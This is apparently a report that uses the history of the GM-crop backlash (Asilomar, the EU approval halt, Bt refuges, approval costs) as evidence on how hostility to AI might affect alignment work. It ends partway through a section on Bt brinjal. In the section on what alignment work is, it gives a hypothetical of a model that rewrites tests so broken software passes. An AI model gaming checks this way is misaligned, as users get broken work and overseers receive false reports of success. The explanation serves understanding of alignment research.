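# What a public backlash against AI could do to safety governance and alignment work: evidence from genetically modified crops

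## Modified crops, the backlash against them, and AI alignment work

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose DNA scientists have changed by inserting genetic material in the laboratory. Farmers have grown them on a large scale since 1996, mainly in the Americas. The main GM crops are soybeans, maize, cotton and canola. In Europe, public opposition grew quickly in the late 1990s. Supermarkets dropped GM ingredients, governments stopped approving new GM crops, and the European Union (EU) rewrote its law on them. Scholars still dispute whether the backlash improved control of risk, kept useful crops from farmers, or moved research and ownership elsewhere.

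Hostility to artificial intelligence (AI) has begun to appear in ballots and bills as well as in polls. It could change the conditions for alignment work, the research and engineering meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Crops and AI differ in many ways, so the backlash against modified crops can suggest what to look for with AI but cannot establish what will happen.

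### How a modified crop is made and what it does for a farmer

*GM plants* (Royal Society, 2016) describes two common ways to insert a new gene into a plant. Biologists can put the gene into *Agrobacterium tumefaciens*, a bacterium that naturally transfers some of its DNA into plants, and let it pass the gene to the plant's cells. Or they can coat tiny metal particles with the DNA and shoot them into the cells. They then grow the cells that took up the gene into whole plants, which pass it on through their seeds. This usually adds one to ten genes to the roughly 30,000 in a plant cell. Conventional breeding mixes all the genes of two plants that can breed with each other, whereas an inserted gene can come from a species the plant can't breed with, such as a bacterium.

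Gene editing is a newer method in which scientists change a plant's own DNA at a chosen place, often without adding foreign genes. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the editing tool CRISPR, has compared it to a surgeon's scalpel. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) pairs her comparison with an older one that likens gene insertion to a blacksmith's hammer.

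Two traits account for most of the modified crops farmers plant. A herbicide-tolerant crop survives a weedkiller sprayed over the whole field. A farmer may need several herbicides to clear the ground before planting ordinary soybeans, but can sow tolerant ones into a weedy field and spray later, usually with glyphosate (sold as Roundup). This also reduces ploughing and soil erosion. Yields do not reliably rise. Quemada (2022), in *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops*, attributes farmers' gains mainly to cheaper weed control and to hours saved, which some farm families spend on paid work elsewhere. However, farmers have to buy the herbicide that matches the seed, and the system keeps farming dependent on chemicals. Total herbicide use has risen as the planted area has grown, although Quemada considers glyphosate less toxic than the products it replaced.

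A Bt crop makes an insect-killing protein taken from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, which organic growers also use as a spray. Pests such as the corn borer, a caterpillar that tunnels into maize stalks, die when they feed on the plant, so farmers spray less insecticide. Quemada cites an estimate that Bt crops have cut pesticide use by 775 million kilograms since 1996. However, insects can evolve resistance to the protein. European regulators therefore recommend that anyone growing more than five hectares of Bt maize also plant a "refuge" of non-Bt plants covering at least a fifth of that area, according to *Note d'appui scientifique et technique* (2026), a review by the French food safety agency Anses. Insects that have not been exposed to the protein survive in the refuge and breed with any resistant ones, which slows the spread of resistance.

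American farmers adopted both traits quickly, though neither gives shoppers a visible benefit. According to USDA's *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States*, herbicide-tolerant seed covered 96 percent of the country's soybean area in 2025, and Bt seed covered 87 percent of its maize area. Most maize now carries both traits.

### From Asilomar to a divided map

People have worried about gene transfer since the technique began. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues reported the first DNA molecule joined from different sources. *Toward two decades of plant biotech* (Halford, 2012) also uses that date as the starting point. Berg had planned to put the hybrid, made from two viruses, into a gut bacterium, but he held back because he feared the altered bacterium might spread to people (Mohorčich, 2018, *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us*). He and other leading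 biologists then published an open letter asking their colleagues for a voluntary moratorium on the work until someone had assessed the risks, and most complied.

In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them life scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and drew up a scheme for judging how dangerous an experiment was and how tightly to contain it. The US National Institutes of Health based its June 1976 guidelines on that scheme. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* disputes the common view that Asilomar proves scientists can govern themselves, pointing to what happened next in Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT. The mayor called a public hearing, a local review board met twice a week through the autumn under threat of a complete ban, and in February 1977 the city council adopted rules stricter than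 the federal ones, with regular laboratory inspections. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

Commercial crops came much later. In May 1994 Calgene, a small Californian firm, began selling a slow-softening tomato with a label and a leaflet explaining how it had made the fruit. Customers bought the tomatoes, but Calgene was bad at growing and trucking them and never made a profit on them. GM seed for the main American field crops went on sale in 1996. Over the next three years, the area planted with GM crops worldwide grew from 1.7 million to 39.9 million hectares.

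Europe turned against GM food in the same three years. Mohorčich reports from Eurobarometer surveys, the EU's regular opinion polls, that opposition rose between 1996 and 1999 from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 51 to 81 percent in Greece. In Austria it was already near 70 percent and hardly changed. (Mohorčich gives two different 1999 figures for Britain, so the direction is more reliable than the exact numbers.) The period began with a trigger event, a widely publicised event that turns latent worry into active opposition whether or not it bears on the technology's real risk. In March 1996 the British government conceded that mad cow disease, which had nothing to do with gene transfer, had probably infected people. Campaigners pressed food shops over GM ingredients. The British chain Iceland Foods removed them from its own-brand goods, and nearly every large European supermarket chain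 followed.

The EU approved one Bt maize, MON810, in April 1998. New approvals then stopped until 2004, although no law required this, because enough national governments refused their consent, some of them openly from June 1999. During the halt, the EU passed new laws on the release of GM organisms and on GM food and feed. These laws rely on the precautionary principle, the rule that serious possible harm can justify restriction before anyone has proven the harm. They are also process-based, which means they apply because of how a plant was made, whereas product-based rules apply because of what a plant is or does. A 2015 law let each member state opt out of GM planting, and 19 did so.

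On 17 June 2026 the EU loosened its position on gene editing. Under the new regulation, edited plants that conventional breeding could also have produced face a simplified procedure, while more heavily altered ones stay under the GM rules, according to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). Lawmakers excluded herbicide-tolerant and insect-killing plants, whose traits started the dispute over GM crops, from the simplified procedure, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*.

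GM crops are still grown mostly in the Americas and very little in the EU. The world's GM area reached a record 216 million hectares in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. The United States, Brazil and Argentina had about 80 percent of the 2024 total, based on figures in Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops*. The EU had 70,317 hectares that year, or roughly 0.03 percent, all of it MON810 and nearly all of it in Spain. But Europeans also use imported GM crops. Spain's livestock farms rely largely on imported GM soybeans, according to Guerrero (2025) in *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture.

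### Opinion, campaign and policy

"Backlash" here means hostile opinion that becomes organised and changes what firms or governments do. It has three stages, none of which leads automatically to the next: opinion, which polls measure; an organised campaign, which puts pressure on someone in particular; and policy, which binds people whether or not they agree.

The NewLeaf potato shows how activist pressure can remove a product from the market without a change in the law, even where hostile opinion alone has little effect. Monsanto, the American seed and chemical company, sold the potato in the United States in the late 1990s as a Bt crop that resisted beetles. In 1997, 23 percent of American consumers told pollsters that they would be less likely to buy food modified for insect resistance, and 27 percent said so in 1999. Yet Bt maize, most of which goes to animals or into processed ingredients,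 more than doubled its share of American fields between 1997 and 2000. The potato fared differently because activists could put pressure on restaurant and catering chains. The chains told growers that they feared campaigns portraying their french fries as GM food, and the growers gave the potato up, although American regulators had approved it and never banned it.

Sweden is a looser example of the gap between opinion and policy. In 1999, 59 percent of Swedes opposed GM food, yet Guerrero lists Sweden among the countries that chose not to opt out of GM planting under the 2015 law. This is limited evidence of a gap, because the poll was old by then and asked about eating GM food, not growing it.

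### What alignment work is

Engineers train an AI model rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. The model produces answers or actions, some process scores them, and training adjusts the model so that it scores higher next time. But the score is only a stand-in for what people want.

Suppose a company trains a model to repair faulty software and scores each repair by running automatic tests. Fixing the fault earns a high score, but so does rewriting the tests so that any program passes, which often takes less effort. A model that learns to rewrite the tests will score well and give its users broken software. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is one of the failures that alignment work tries to prevent. Some researchers design scoring that is harder to cheat. Others search records of a model's behaviour for signs of cheating, study its internal workings, or test it before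 release in situations designed to expose bad training. Preventing these failures becomes more important as people give models longer tasks with less supervision.

AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ alignment teams. University groups, nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute work on the same problems. Researchers outside the companies often need a developer's permission to study a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. A backlash could therefore affect alignment work unintentionally, by changing what companies may train, what they spend money on, or which outside researchers they give access to.

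### Three readings of the crop history and two forecasts for AI

On one reading, the backlash improved risk governance, meaning the rules, bodies and tests a society uses to find, judge and limit a technology's dangers. Outsiders forced attention to questions that developers had not asked, and answering them became routine. The Cambridge review board is an early example. A current one is the yearly monitoring of MON810 maize, in which Anses's experts have pressed the seed's owner to ask Spanish farmers about teosinte. This wild relative of maize can cross with the crop and pick up its insect-killing gene. The company considers reporting on teosinte unjustified.

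People who think the backlash blocked benefits start from the safety record. Quemada lists scientific bodies, including the World Health Organization and the US National Academies, that judged food from approved GM crops safe. Quemada also cites an estimate that the crops added $225 billion to farm income between 1996 and 2018, half of it in developing countries. If the safety judgments and the estimate are right, European resistance gave up large benefits and prevented little harm. Quemada argues that it also shaped policy in Africa, where farmers had more to gain.

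The displacement reading concerns where the work went and who came to control it. Guerrero finds that European rules discourage Spanish research because nobody can be confident of ever selling the result. Guerrero also reports that there are still very few notices of open field trials and that no new Spanish GM crop is likely to reach the market within five years. Guerrero writes for a department that promotes American farm exports, so the complaint about the rules is not neutral, though the count of field trials comes from an EU database.

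These readings can all be true because they concern different outcomes. MON810 in Spain fits all of them. Regulators watch it closely. It brought farmers in Spain and Portugal an estimated €285 million over 21 years, a gain that growers in most of Europe had no chance to make. It is now "obsolete", in Guerrero's word, and has no approved successor. The readings disagree about whether the extra control prevented enough harm to justify the other two effects.

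There are two forecasts for AI, and so far both rest more on argument than on results. The hopeful one is that a backlash would create the public pressure for regulation that is now missing, and that alignment work might gain from the rules and money that followed. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that Americans broadly favour strong AI regulation but rank it low among their concerns, and that lobbyists and officials settle low-ranking issues. Without mass mobilisation, policy would then favour speed. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* likewise suggests that safety advocates may get nowhere without a broader base. The benefit to alignment work is the least certain part of this forecast, since a law can restrict AI without funding or requiring any research.

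In the September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht expects a popular AI safety movement to do harm. It would have to recruit people worried about jobs, the environment or the power of technology firms, and their concerns could come to dominate it. It would also need simple, lasting demands, while useful safety policy has to change as the technology does. Leicht gives the example of a pause, a temporary halt to training models above some level of capability or computing power. A movement that had committed to pausing at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would by now be defending an unworkable demand. Leicht also expects that the public would blame careful researchers for the movement's excesses.

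However, Leicht objects to safety groups building a movement on purpose, and welcomes public hostility that they did not prompt. This is the distinction drawn for the potato between a campaign and public opinion. In the same essay, Leicht credits unprompted opposition with helping to persuade 99 US senators to strike down a proposed federal ban on state AI laws.

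## The case that the backlash improved risk governance

People who credit the backlash with better governance object to how little GM food had been checked and to who had checked it. They do not usually claim that it was making anyone ill. When the first GM crops went on sale, companies supplied nearly all the safety data, regulators did much of their work out of public view, and American shoppers could not tell which foods contained GM ingredients. Defenders of the backlash think most of this would have continued if campaigners, supermarkets and some governments had not put pressure on companies and regulators.

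*Regulating Gene-Edited Crops*, a 2018 essay by the policy scholar Jennifer Kuzma in Issues in Science and Technology, makes this case for the United States. Since 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has invited companies to submit toxicity and allergy tests on GM foods, but has not required them to. The agency does not declare a food safe, and tells the company only that it has "no further questions". GM labels remained voluntary for the first twenty years, although more than 90 percent of consumers wanted them. Kuzma is not hostile to gene-edited crops, but warns that developers will provoke the opposition they fear if they avoid oversight or rename the technique "precision breeding". In Kuzma's surveys and interviews, over 60 percent of biotechnology experts from several fields supported mandatory oversight before sale.

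Kuzma also denies that regulation can be purely scientific. Even if officials know exactly how harm rises with dose, they must still decide how much harm to accept, and that decision depends on values. In *Designs on Nature* (2005), Sheila Jasanoff compares biotechnology policy in Britain, Germany and the United States, and similarly traces the differences to what each public expects of official experts. Andy Stirling of the University of Sussex distinguishes risk, where people can list the outcomes and estimate the odds, from ignorance, where they have not thought of the outcome. Stirling treats precaution mainly as a reason to ask more people more questions and to compare a GM crop with other ways of solving the farmer's problem, and less as a reason for bans.

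The sociologist Brian Wynne also made a practical argument for public participation. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, rain left radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria in northern England. Government scientists expected a ban on selling sheep to last three weeks, but the last restrictions ended in 2012. The scientists had relied on how caesium behaves in clay, which binds it. In the acid peat of the hills, it kept passing into the grass. When they tested a treatment on sheep in fenced plots, farmers warned that hill sheep do badly when penned, and the scientists eventually gave up the experiment. A safety assessment of a crop likewise depends on assumptions about how farmers will sow, spray and store it, and people outside the laboratory may know which are wrong.

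### What Europe added

A 1990 European directive already required official consent before anyone released or sold a GM organism. Its replacement, the European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), grew out of a Commission review in December 1996, when the backlash had barely begun. Campaigners therefore deserve little credit for the decision to revise the law. They have a better claim to have influenced the new law's contents, because governments negotiated them while opposition was near its height.

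Under the old directive, consents did not expire, companies had no general duty to look for harm after approval, and each government could choose whether to consult the public about field trials. The new directive limited consents to ten years and required renewal for products already on the market. Every application to sell a GM organism had to include a plan for monitoring its effects, including delayed and indirect ones, and governments had to consult the public on trials. The preamble, which is not binding, also calls for publicly funded independent research with access to the companies' material.

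Two regulations followed in 2003. Regulation 1829/2003 stopped companies from selling refined oils and other GM-derived foods after merely notifying officials that the products were "substantially equivalent" to existing foods. It also sent applications for GM food and feed to the new European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). Regulation 1830/2003 requires a firm that sells GM grain to tell the buyer so in writing and pass on the crop's identifying code. Firms must keep these records for five years so that officials can trace and withdraw a product. Labels became compulsory even for oil that contains no detectable modified DNA. Meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on GM feed still need no label, which is a large exception because livestock eat most of the GM soy and maize that Europe imports.

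According to the European Commission, gene-edited plants remain under these rules until 17 July 2028, when the law adopted in June 2026 begins to apply. Davies (2026) reports in *EU passes gene editing regulation* that the lightly edited plants in the law's simpler category will then need a label on the seed bag but not on the food.

### One maize from application to approval

On 10 March 2023 Corteva, an American seed company, applied in the Netherlands to import and sell a GM maize code-named DP202216 × NK603 × DAS-40278-9 for food, feed and processing. It did not ask for permission to grow the maize in Europe. The maize is a cross of three existing GM maizes. It tolerates several herbicides, including glyphosate, glufosinate and 2,4-D, and one of maize's own genes has been made more active in it to raise yields. The application included a risk assessment, data on the plant and a monitoring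 plan.

Dutch officials passed the file to EFSA within three days. EFSA declared it complete on 20 June, and national authorities then had three months to comment. EFSA's panel on GM organisms normally aims to finish within six months, but that period pauses whenever the panel asks for more data. The panel adopted its opinion on 30 October 2025.

EFSA's scientists reviewed Corteva's experiments, some of them unpublished, along with the national comments and the scientific literature, but ran no experiments themselves. In *Assessment of genetically modified maize DP202216 × NK603 × DAS‐40278‐9*, Casacuberta, Barro and colleagues (2025) report checking that the inserted DNA was still intact after the crossing and that the plant made about as much of each new protein as its parents did. They also compared the plant in field trials with a similar non-GM maize and followed up two differences,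 in the fibre of the forage and in a fatty acid in the grain.

The panel also considered a possible problem that separate assessments of the parents could not have revealed. One parent tolerates 2,4-D, which imitates the plant hormone auxin, and another has the turned-up gene, which affects how the plant responds to auxin. The panel concluded that the combination raised no safety concern. Corteva supplied no experimental data for two simpler crosses that breeders could sell separately, and the panel inferred their safety from the parents and the other crosses.

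EFSA opened the non-confidential part of the file to public comment for three weeks in early 2025 and received no comments. Posting a technical dossier on a website falls short of the kind of participation that Wynne and Stirling have in mind.

The decision then passed to the member states. A qualified majority requires the agreement of at least 55 percent of them, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. They reached no qualified majority for or against the maize on 27 April 2026, or at the appeal stage on 2 June. The Commission is legally required to decide after two failed votes, as the University of Reading noted about earlier maize approvals. It authorised the maize on 29 June, more than three years after the application.

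The European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Decision* (2026) set out the conditions of approval for Corteva's genetically modified maize. The approval lasts ten years, and Corteva has to report every year on its monitoring. A public register lists the maize, and officials have a published method for detecting it in a shipment. Labels must identify it as genetically modified, and grain for uses other than food must also carry the words "not for cultivation".

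### Deadlocked votes and the mad cow objection

Votes of this kind are common, and neither side likes them. Seed companies complain that governments withhold support from crops that the EU's own scientists have judged safe. In *Genetically modified maize DP202216 x NK603 x DAS-40278-9 and its sub-combinations* (2026), the European Parliament complains that the Commission keeps approving crops without a majority behind it, which it calls a "persistent democratic deficit". Parliament also objects that EFSA's GM panel does not assess what herbicides break down into inside a tolerant plant, because that is outside the panel's remit. The resolution passed by 417 votes to 167. By 21 October 2026, Parliament had passed 31 such objections in the current term, none of them binding, according to Votemap's *Objection to the renewal of the authorisation for GM soya MON 87769*.

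Defenders of the system reply that the scientists and the governments are answering different questions. EFSA can judge whether the grain is as safe as ordinary maize, but not whether Europe should buy a crop that ties farmers abroad more closely to herbicides. A government may vote on that second question without disputing the science. The deadlock did not keep this maize out, although it has had more serious effects on planting within Europe. This argument is a reasonable defence of the assessment, but it supports less well the claim that the backlash gave the public a voice, since governments can leave an unpopular decision to the Commission and a parliamentary majority can object 31 times without effect.

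The other objection is that Europe would have reformed anyway because of mad cow disease. British officials reassured people about beef for years before reversing themselves in March 1996, and the ministry responsible for food safety also promoted farming. In 1997 the Commission moved its scientific committees away from the departments that dealt with industry and agriculture. Dioxin then contaminated Belgian animal feed in 1999. The Commission proposed an independent food authority in January 2000, and the law founding EFSA followed two years later. EFSA covers all food, and the food scares are enough to explain why it exists.

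GM foods got their own identifying codes, written records and ten-year licences, when most other foods did not. The food scares do not explain this difference, but the GM dispute is directly linked to it. In June 1999 the governments that openly blocked approvals said they would do so until the EU had rules on labelling and traceability. It is fairest to credit the independent assessor mainly to the food scares and the special controls on GM products mainly to the backlash.

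### Three American agencies and a treaty

American regulators faced less public pressure and got no new law. In 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework, which divided GM products among three agencies under existing laws. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) handles risks to plants, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) handles pesticides, including the proteins in Bt crops, and the FDA handles food and feed.

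The framework is meant to regulate products rather than methods, but whether USDA regulates a plant depends partly on how it was made. A GM plant comes under USDA's rules if it contains DNA from a plant pest or if officials think the plant may itself be a pest. In the 1980s the rules covered nearly all GM plants, because developers used DNA from *Agrobacterium* or a plant virus to make their inserted genes work. Gene editing often needs neither. According to Kuzma, USDA told developers, without consulting the public or an advisory committee, that a number of edited plants fell outside its rules. Kuzma also describes a herbicide-tolerant golf-course grass that escaped from trials in Oregon and clogged irrigation ditches. USDA still cleared it in 2017, on the grounds that its powers covered plant pests, not weeds.

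USDA's control also ends early. The agency has no authority to keep regulating a plant once it finds that the plant is not a pest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026). Its process has no equivalent of the annual reports and ten-year renewals that Corteva faces in Europe.

In 2020 USDA exempted many plants that conventional breeding could also have produced. Reviews under the new system took about 41 days on average. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, complained that most modified and edited plants would escape oversight. Farm and environmental groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 a federal court in California struck the reform down for breaching the law on how agencies make rules. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the judge rejected the groups' argument that USDA had to use its powers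 over weeds. The ruling brought back the older rules, including a regulatory trigger that Kuzma considers largely unrelated to risk.

Companies are using the restored system. *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that USDA opened a petition from Pioneer, a Corteva company, for an insect-resistant maize to public comment on 9 November 2026. USDA's draft assessment found the maize unlikely to pose a greater pest risk than its unmodified parent. But USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) raises the possibility of dropping separate rules for engineered organisms, because decades of reviews have not revealed a distinct set of pest risks. That finding counts against the view that GM plants needed special controls, although it covers only the risks USDA has looked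 for.

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty that governments adopted in 2000, has spread part of the European approach abroad. Under it, an exporter needs the importing country's consent before first sending it living GM organisms for release, such as seed for planting, and the country can refuse even when the evidence of harm is uncertain. Grain for food or processing faces lighter rules, mainly documents with the shipment and a notice in a shared online database, where the Commission also has to announce approvals like Corteva's. More than 170 parties have joined. The United States has not, but its exporters still have to meet the import rules of countries that have.

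### The refuge rule

Bt refuges are the best test of the argument that the backlash improved risk governance. Outsiders pressed for a particular rule, the EPA adopted it, and entomologists have measured the results for decades. Because the EPA is a US regulator, the case is stronger evidence for the benefits of outside pressure than for those of European law.

A resistance gene is of little use to an insect in an ordinary field, but in a Bt field an insect that survives because of it has almost no competition. If the plant makes enough of the Bt protein, an insect needs two copies of the gene to survive, one from each parent. When the gene's frequency in a pest population is 0.001, about one insect in a million carries two copies (0.001 × 0.001) and about one in 500 carries a single copy. The table shows what happens to ten million caterpillars over one generation, assuming that the crop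 kills every insect without two copies and that every insect in the refuge survives.

| Copies of the resistance gene | Caterpillars hatching | Survivors if every field is Bt | Survivors with a 20 percent refuge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,980,010 | 0 | 1,996,002 |
| One | 19,980 | 0 | 3,996 |
| Two | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without a refuge, the ten survivors can mate only with each other, and all their offspring can eat the crop. A refuge provides two million other moths to mate with, so nearly all the survivors' offspring inherit only one copy of the gene, and those that hatch on Bt plants die. The gene's frequency rises only from 0.001 to 0.001004 in one generation, and it takes about 250 generations to reach one half.

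The result depends heavily on the dose. If the plant is not toxic enough to kill insects carrying one copy of the resistance gene, the gene's frequency rises about fivefold in the first generation and passes one half in the sixth, even with the same refuge. The refuge also has to be close enough to the crop for moths from the two areas to meet.

Entomologists had worked out the theory of refuges before any Bt crop went on sale. Refuges are areas of ordinary crops that slow the evolution of resistance in pests. Organic growers had the most to lose from resistance because they used Bt sprays, and moths in Hawaii had evolved resistance to such sprays by 1990. The EPA required refuges for Bt cotton from 1996 but left them mostly voluntary for maize. Greenpeace, together with an international federation of organic growers and other groups, petitioned the agency in 1997 to withdraw its approvals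 of Bt crops, and sued in 1999. The Union of Concerned Scientists campaigned for larger refuges, and the EPA's scientific advisers also supported compulsory ones. From the 2000 season the agency required farmers who grew Bt maize to plant at least 20 percent ordinary maize in the main maize states, and 50 percent in cotton areas. Seed companies and maize growers helped design the plan, so the campaigners can claim only part of the credit.

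The companies' own surveys showed about nine in ten maize growers following the refuge rule in the early 2000s, but only about three in four by 2008, according to an analysis by the Center for Science in the Public Interest. The EPA later let companies mix ordinary seed into the bag for many maize products, so that farmers plant the refuge automatically. But caterpillars can crawl between the two kinds of plant and take in too little toxin to kill those with one copy of the resistance gene.

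Most Arizona growers planted their refuges, and pink bollworm, a cotton pest, remained susceptible through the first ten years of Bt cotton. From 2006 the state relied mainly on releasing sterile moths, so the later years are weaker evidence about refuges. Indian farmers mostly ignored the requirement, and by 2009 the same insect had evolved resistance to the first Bt cotton sold there. Other differences between the two places may have contributed, but the theory predicts this result.

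The worldwide record is more mixed. Bruce Tabashnik, Jeffrey Fabrick and Yves Carrière reviewed the first 25 years of Bt crops in *Global patterns of insect resistance to transgenic Bt crops* (2023). They counted 73 cases, each a combination of one pest, one country and one Bt protein. By 2020, resistance had made the crop less effective in 26 of them, up from three in 2005. In another 30, the insects had not become less susceptible, and plentiful refuges were among the conditions that favoured this outcome.

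The western corn rootworm, a beetle whose larvae eat maize roots, shows the harm a weak rule can do. The first Bt maize against it, sold from 2003, left too many larvae alive for the usual refuge to be expected to delay resistance for long. Most of the EPA's scientific advisers had favoured a refuge of 50 percent, but the agency required 20 percent. By 2009, resistant rootworms were damaging Bt maize in Iowa.

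## The case that the backlash blocked useful crops without adding safety

Critics of the backlash accept refuges, which kept a useful crop effective for longer, but object to controls that kept crops from farmers altogether. Some of these controls continued even after bodies such as the World Health Organization had judged food from approved crops safe. While regulators kept checking, farmers lost harvests to insects or spent money on sprays.

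The political scientist Robert Paarlberg made the best-known version of the argument in *Starved for Science* (2008). Europeans are well fed and few of them farm, so they lost almost nothing by rejecting GM crops. They accepted genetically engineered medicines, which helped them directly. In Paarlberg's account, African governments then copied European rules under the influence of aid donors, campaign groups and buyers of their exports, even though most of their citizens farmed for a living and harvested little. In 2002 Zambia's government refused GM maize as food aid during a severe food shortage, although Americans had been eating GM maize for years.

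Results from countries that grow GM crops support part of this. In 2014 the agricultural economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim pooled 147 studies and found that GM crops had on average raised yields by 22 percent and farmers' profits by 68 percent, with larger gains in developing countries. German government and EU research grants paid for that work. The estimate of $225 billion in extra farm income that Quemada cites comes from Graham Brookes and Peter Barfoot, consultants whose calculations Monsanto and later Bayer helped to fund. Both sets of figures describe crops that farmers had chosen to grow, so they are only a rough guide to what a blocked crop would have achieved.

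### Europe's halt in approvals

Accounts of the European halt give different start dates because they count different approvals. BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999) dates the last approval of a GM crop to April 1998. *Question and Answers on the regulation of GMOs in the EU*, a Commission fact sheet in Times Higher Education, gives October 1998, when the EU approved some GM carnations.

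Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg made the halt explicit in a declaration at the June 1999 meeting of environment ministers. Europaudvalget's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), a Danish parliamentary paper, records that seven more governments promised not to authorise any GMO until it was shown to do no harm to health or the environment. Together the two groups made up twelve of the fifteen EU members. The Commission replied that it had a "clear legal obligation" to keep processing applications, BioWorld reported, but it could not make governments vote for them. Thirteen applications were still waiting when the old directive lapsed in 2002.

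The halt ended on 19 May 2004, when the European Commission (2004) authorised a GM sweet maize called Bt11 as food, but not for planting in Europe. The halt had lasted about five and a half years counting from the carnations, or almost five counting from the ministers' declarations. Since 2004 the EU has approved only one more GM crop for planting, a potato for industrial starch, in 2010, and an EU court annulled that approval three years later.

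The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. European officials told the WTO panel that no moratorium existed. In September 2006 the panel found that one had been in force from June 1999 until at least August 2003, the month the WTO set up the panel, and that it had caused "undue delay", according to the US trade representative's summary, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. The panel also found undue delay for 24 of the 27 products in dispute. It ruled against individual governments' bans on products the EU had already approved, because no adequate risk assessment supported the bans.

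Telos' *GMO's, WTO and the EU* points out that the WTO panel did not consider whether GM products are safe in general, or whether the EU may require approval for them, although supporters of GM crops often treat the ruling as a verdict on safety. The panel also declined to decide whether the precautionary principle is a general rule of international law. The finding on national bans helps the critics most, because it concerned governments that restricted products without the evidence their treaty obligations required.

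The ruling did little to open Europe to growing genetically modified crops. The EU did not appeal, and it settled with Canada in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service (2010). The United States asked for permission to retaliate in January 2008, then agreed with the EU to suspend the request. Thirteen years later, the EU was still sending the WTO status reports on the American case (European Union, 2021).

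### Planting bans without a safety reason

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015) made it easier for governments to keep GM crops out. While an application is pending, a government can ask the company to exclude its territory. After approval, it can ban planting for reasons such as land use, town planning or social and economic effects, as World Grain's *19 E.U. nations opt out of GM crop cultivation* explains. These reasons must differ from those the EU's environmental risk assessment already covers. Nineteen states opted out by the October 2015 deadline, some for only part of their territory.

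Companies hardly resisted. BVL, the German food safety authority, notes in *National prohibitions* that the applicants did not object to Germany's request. Monsanto had already said in 2013 that it would seek no new approvals for planting in Europe, according to *GM Maize Area in Spain Increases by 20%* (2013) from ISAAA, an organisation that promotes GM crops.

A country may reasonably reject a style of farming it dislikes, and the law lets it do so openly. But a ban on those grounds can't also count as protection against a danger that the EU's assessors missed, so the critics are right that it added no safety.

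The cost to European farmers is less clear. *Europe*, by Inf'OGM, a French group critical of GM crops, reports that farmers in four EU countries grew 136,338 hectares of MON810 maize in 2016. By 2022 only Spain and Portugal were growing it, on about 70,000 hectares. Guerrero expected almost 70,000 in Spain alone for 2025. Nine countries never opted out, yet seven of them grow none. MON810 is worth its price only where the corn borer is a serious pest, and even in Spain about three quarters of the crop is in the Ebro valley. Guerrero also partly blames water shortages for the decline in Spanish maize. The bans on this one maize therefore probably cost less than a comparison with the world's 216 million hectares suggests. Any large loss would have to come from crops that nobody offered to European farmers.

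### The price of getting a trait approved

High approval costs may have kept some crops from being developed. Henry Miller, who once ran the FDA's biotechnology office, argues that rules aimed at genetic modification itself priced universities and small firms out of the market. In *Tales of Woe* (2019), he cites a survey of GM traits that reached the market between 2008 and 2012. Taking a trait from discovery to authorisation cost companies an average of $136 million and took around 13 years. Regulatory testing and registration accounted for $35.1 million of the cost, or about 26 percent. A later survey, of traits introduced between 2017 and 2022, found that the average cost had fallen to $115 million, but the time had risen to 16.5 years and the regulatory share to about 38 percent, or $43 million.

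CropLife International, the trade association of the large seed and pesticide companies, commissioned both surveys, and the companies supplied the figures. Miller also has industry ties. Forbes took down Miller's articles in 2017 after court documents showed that Monsanto had supplied the draft of one of them. In 2007 the economist Nicholas Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues put the cost of compliance for a GM maize much lower, at roughly $6 million to $15 million.

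Even the lower figure is more than most public breeders of cassava or cowpeas can spend, which supports Miller's point about who can afford to take part. The surveys are weaker evidence for blaming the backlash in particular, because they cover approvals around the world, including in the United States, where the public put less pressure on regulators. And without regulatory costs, the average trait would still have cost about $100 million in the first survey and $72 million in the second.

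### Bt brinjal in India and the Kenyan ban

Brinjal is the Indian name for aubergine. Its main pest, a caterpillar, tunnels into the shoots and fruit, where sprays can't easily reach it, so farmers spray repeatedly. Mahyco, an Indian seed company part-owned by Monsanto, developed a Bt version, and India's biotechnology regulators approved it on 14 October 2009. Jairam Ramesh, the environment minister, then held public hearings in seven cities and imposed a moratorium on 9 February 2010, citing opposition from state governments and a lack of independent tests. The moratorium was still in force in 2025.

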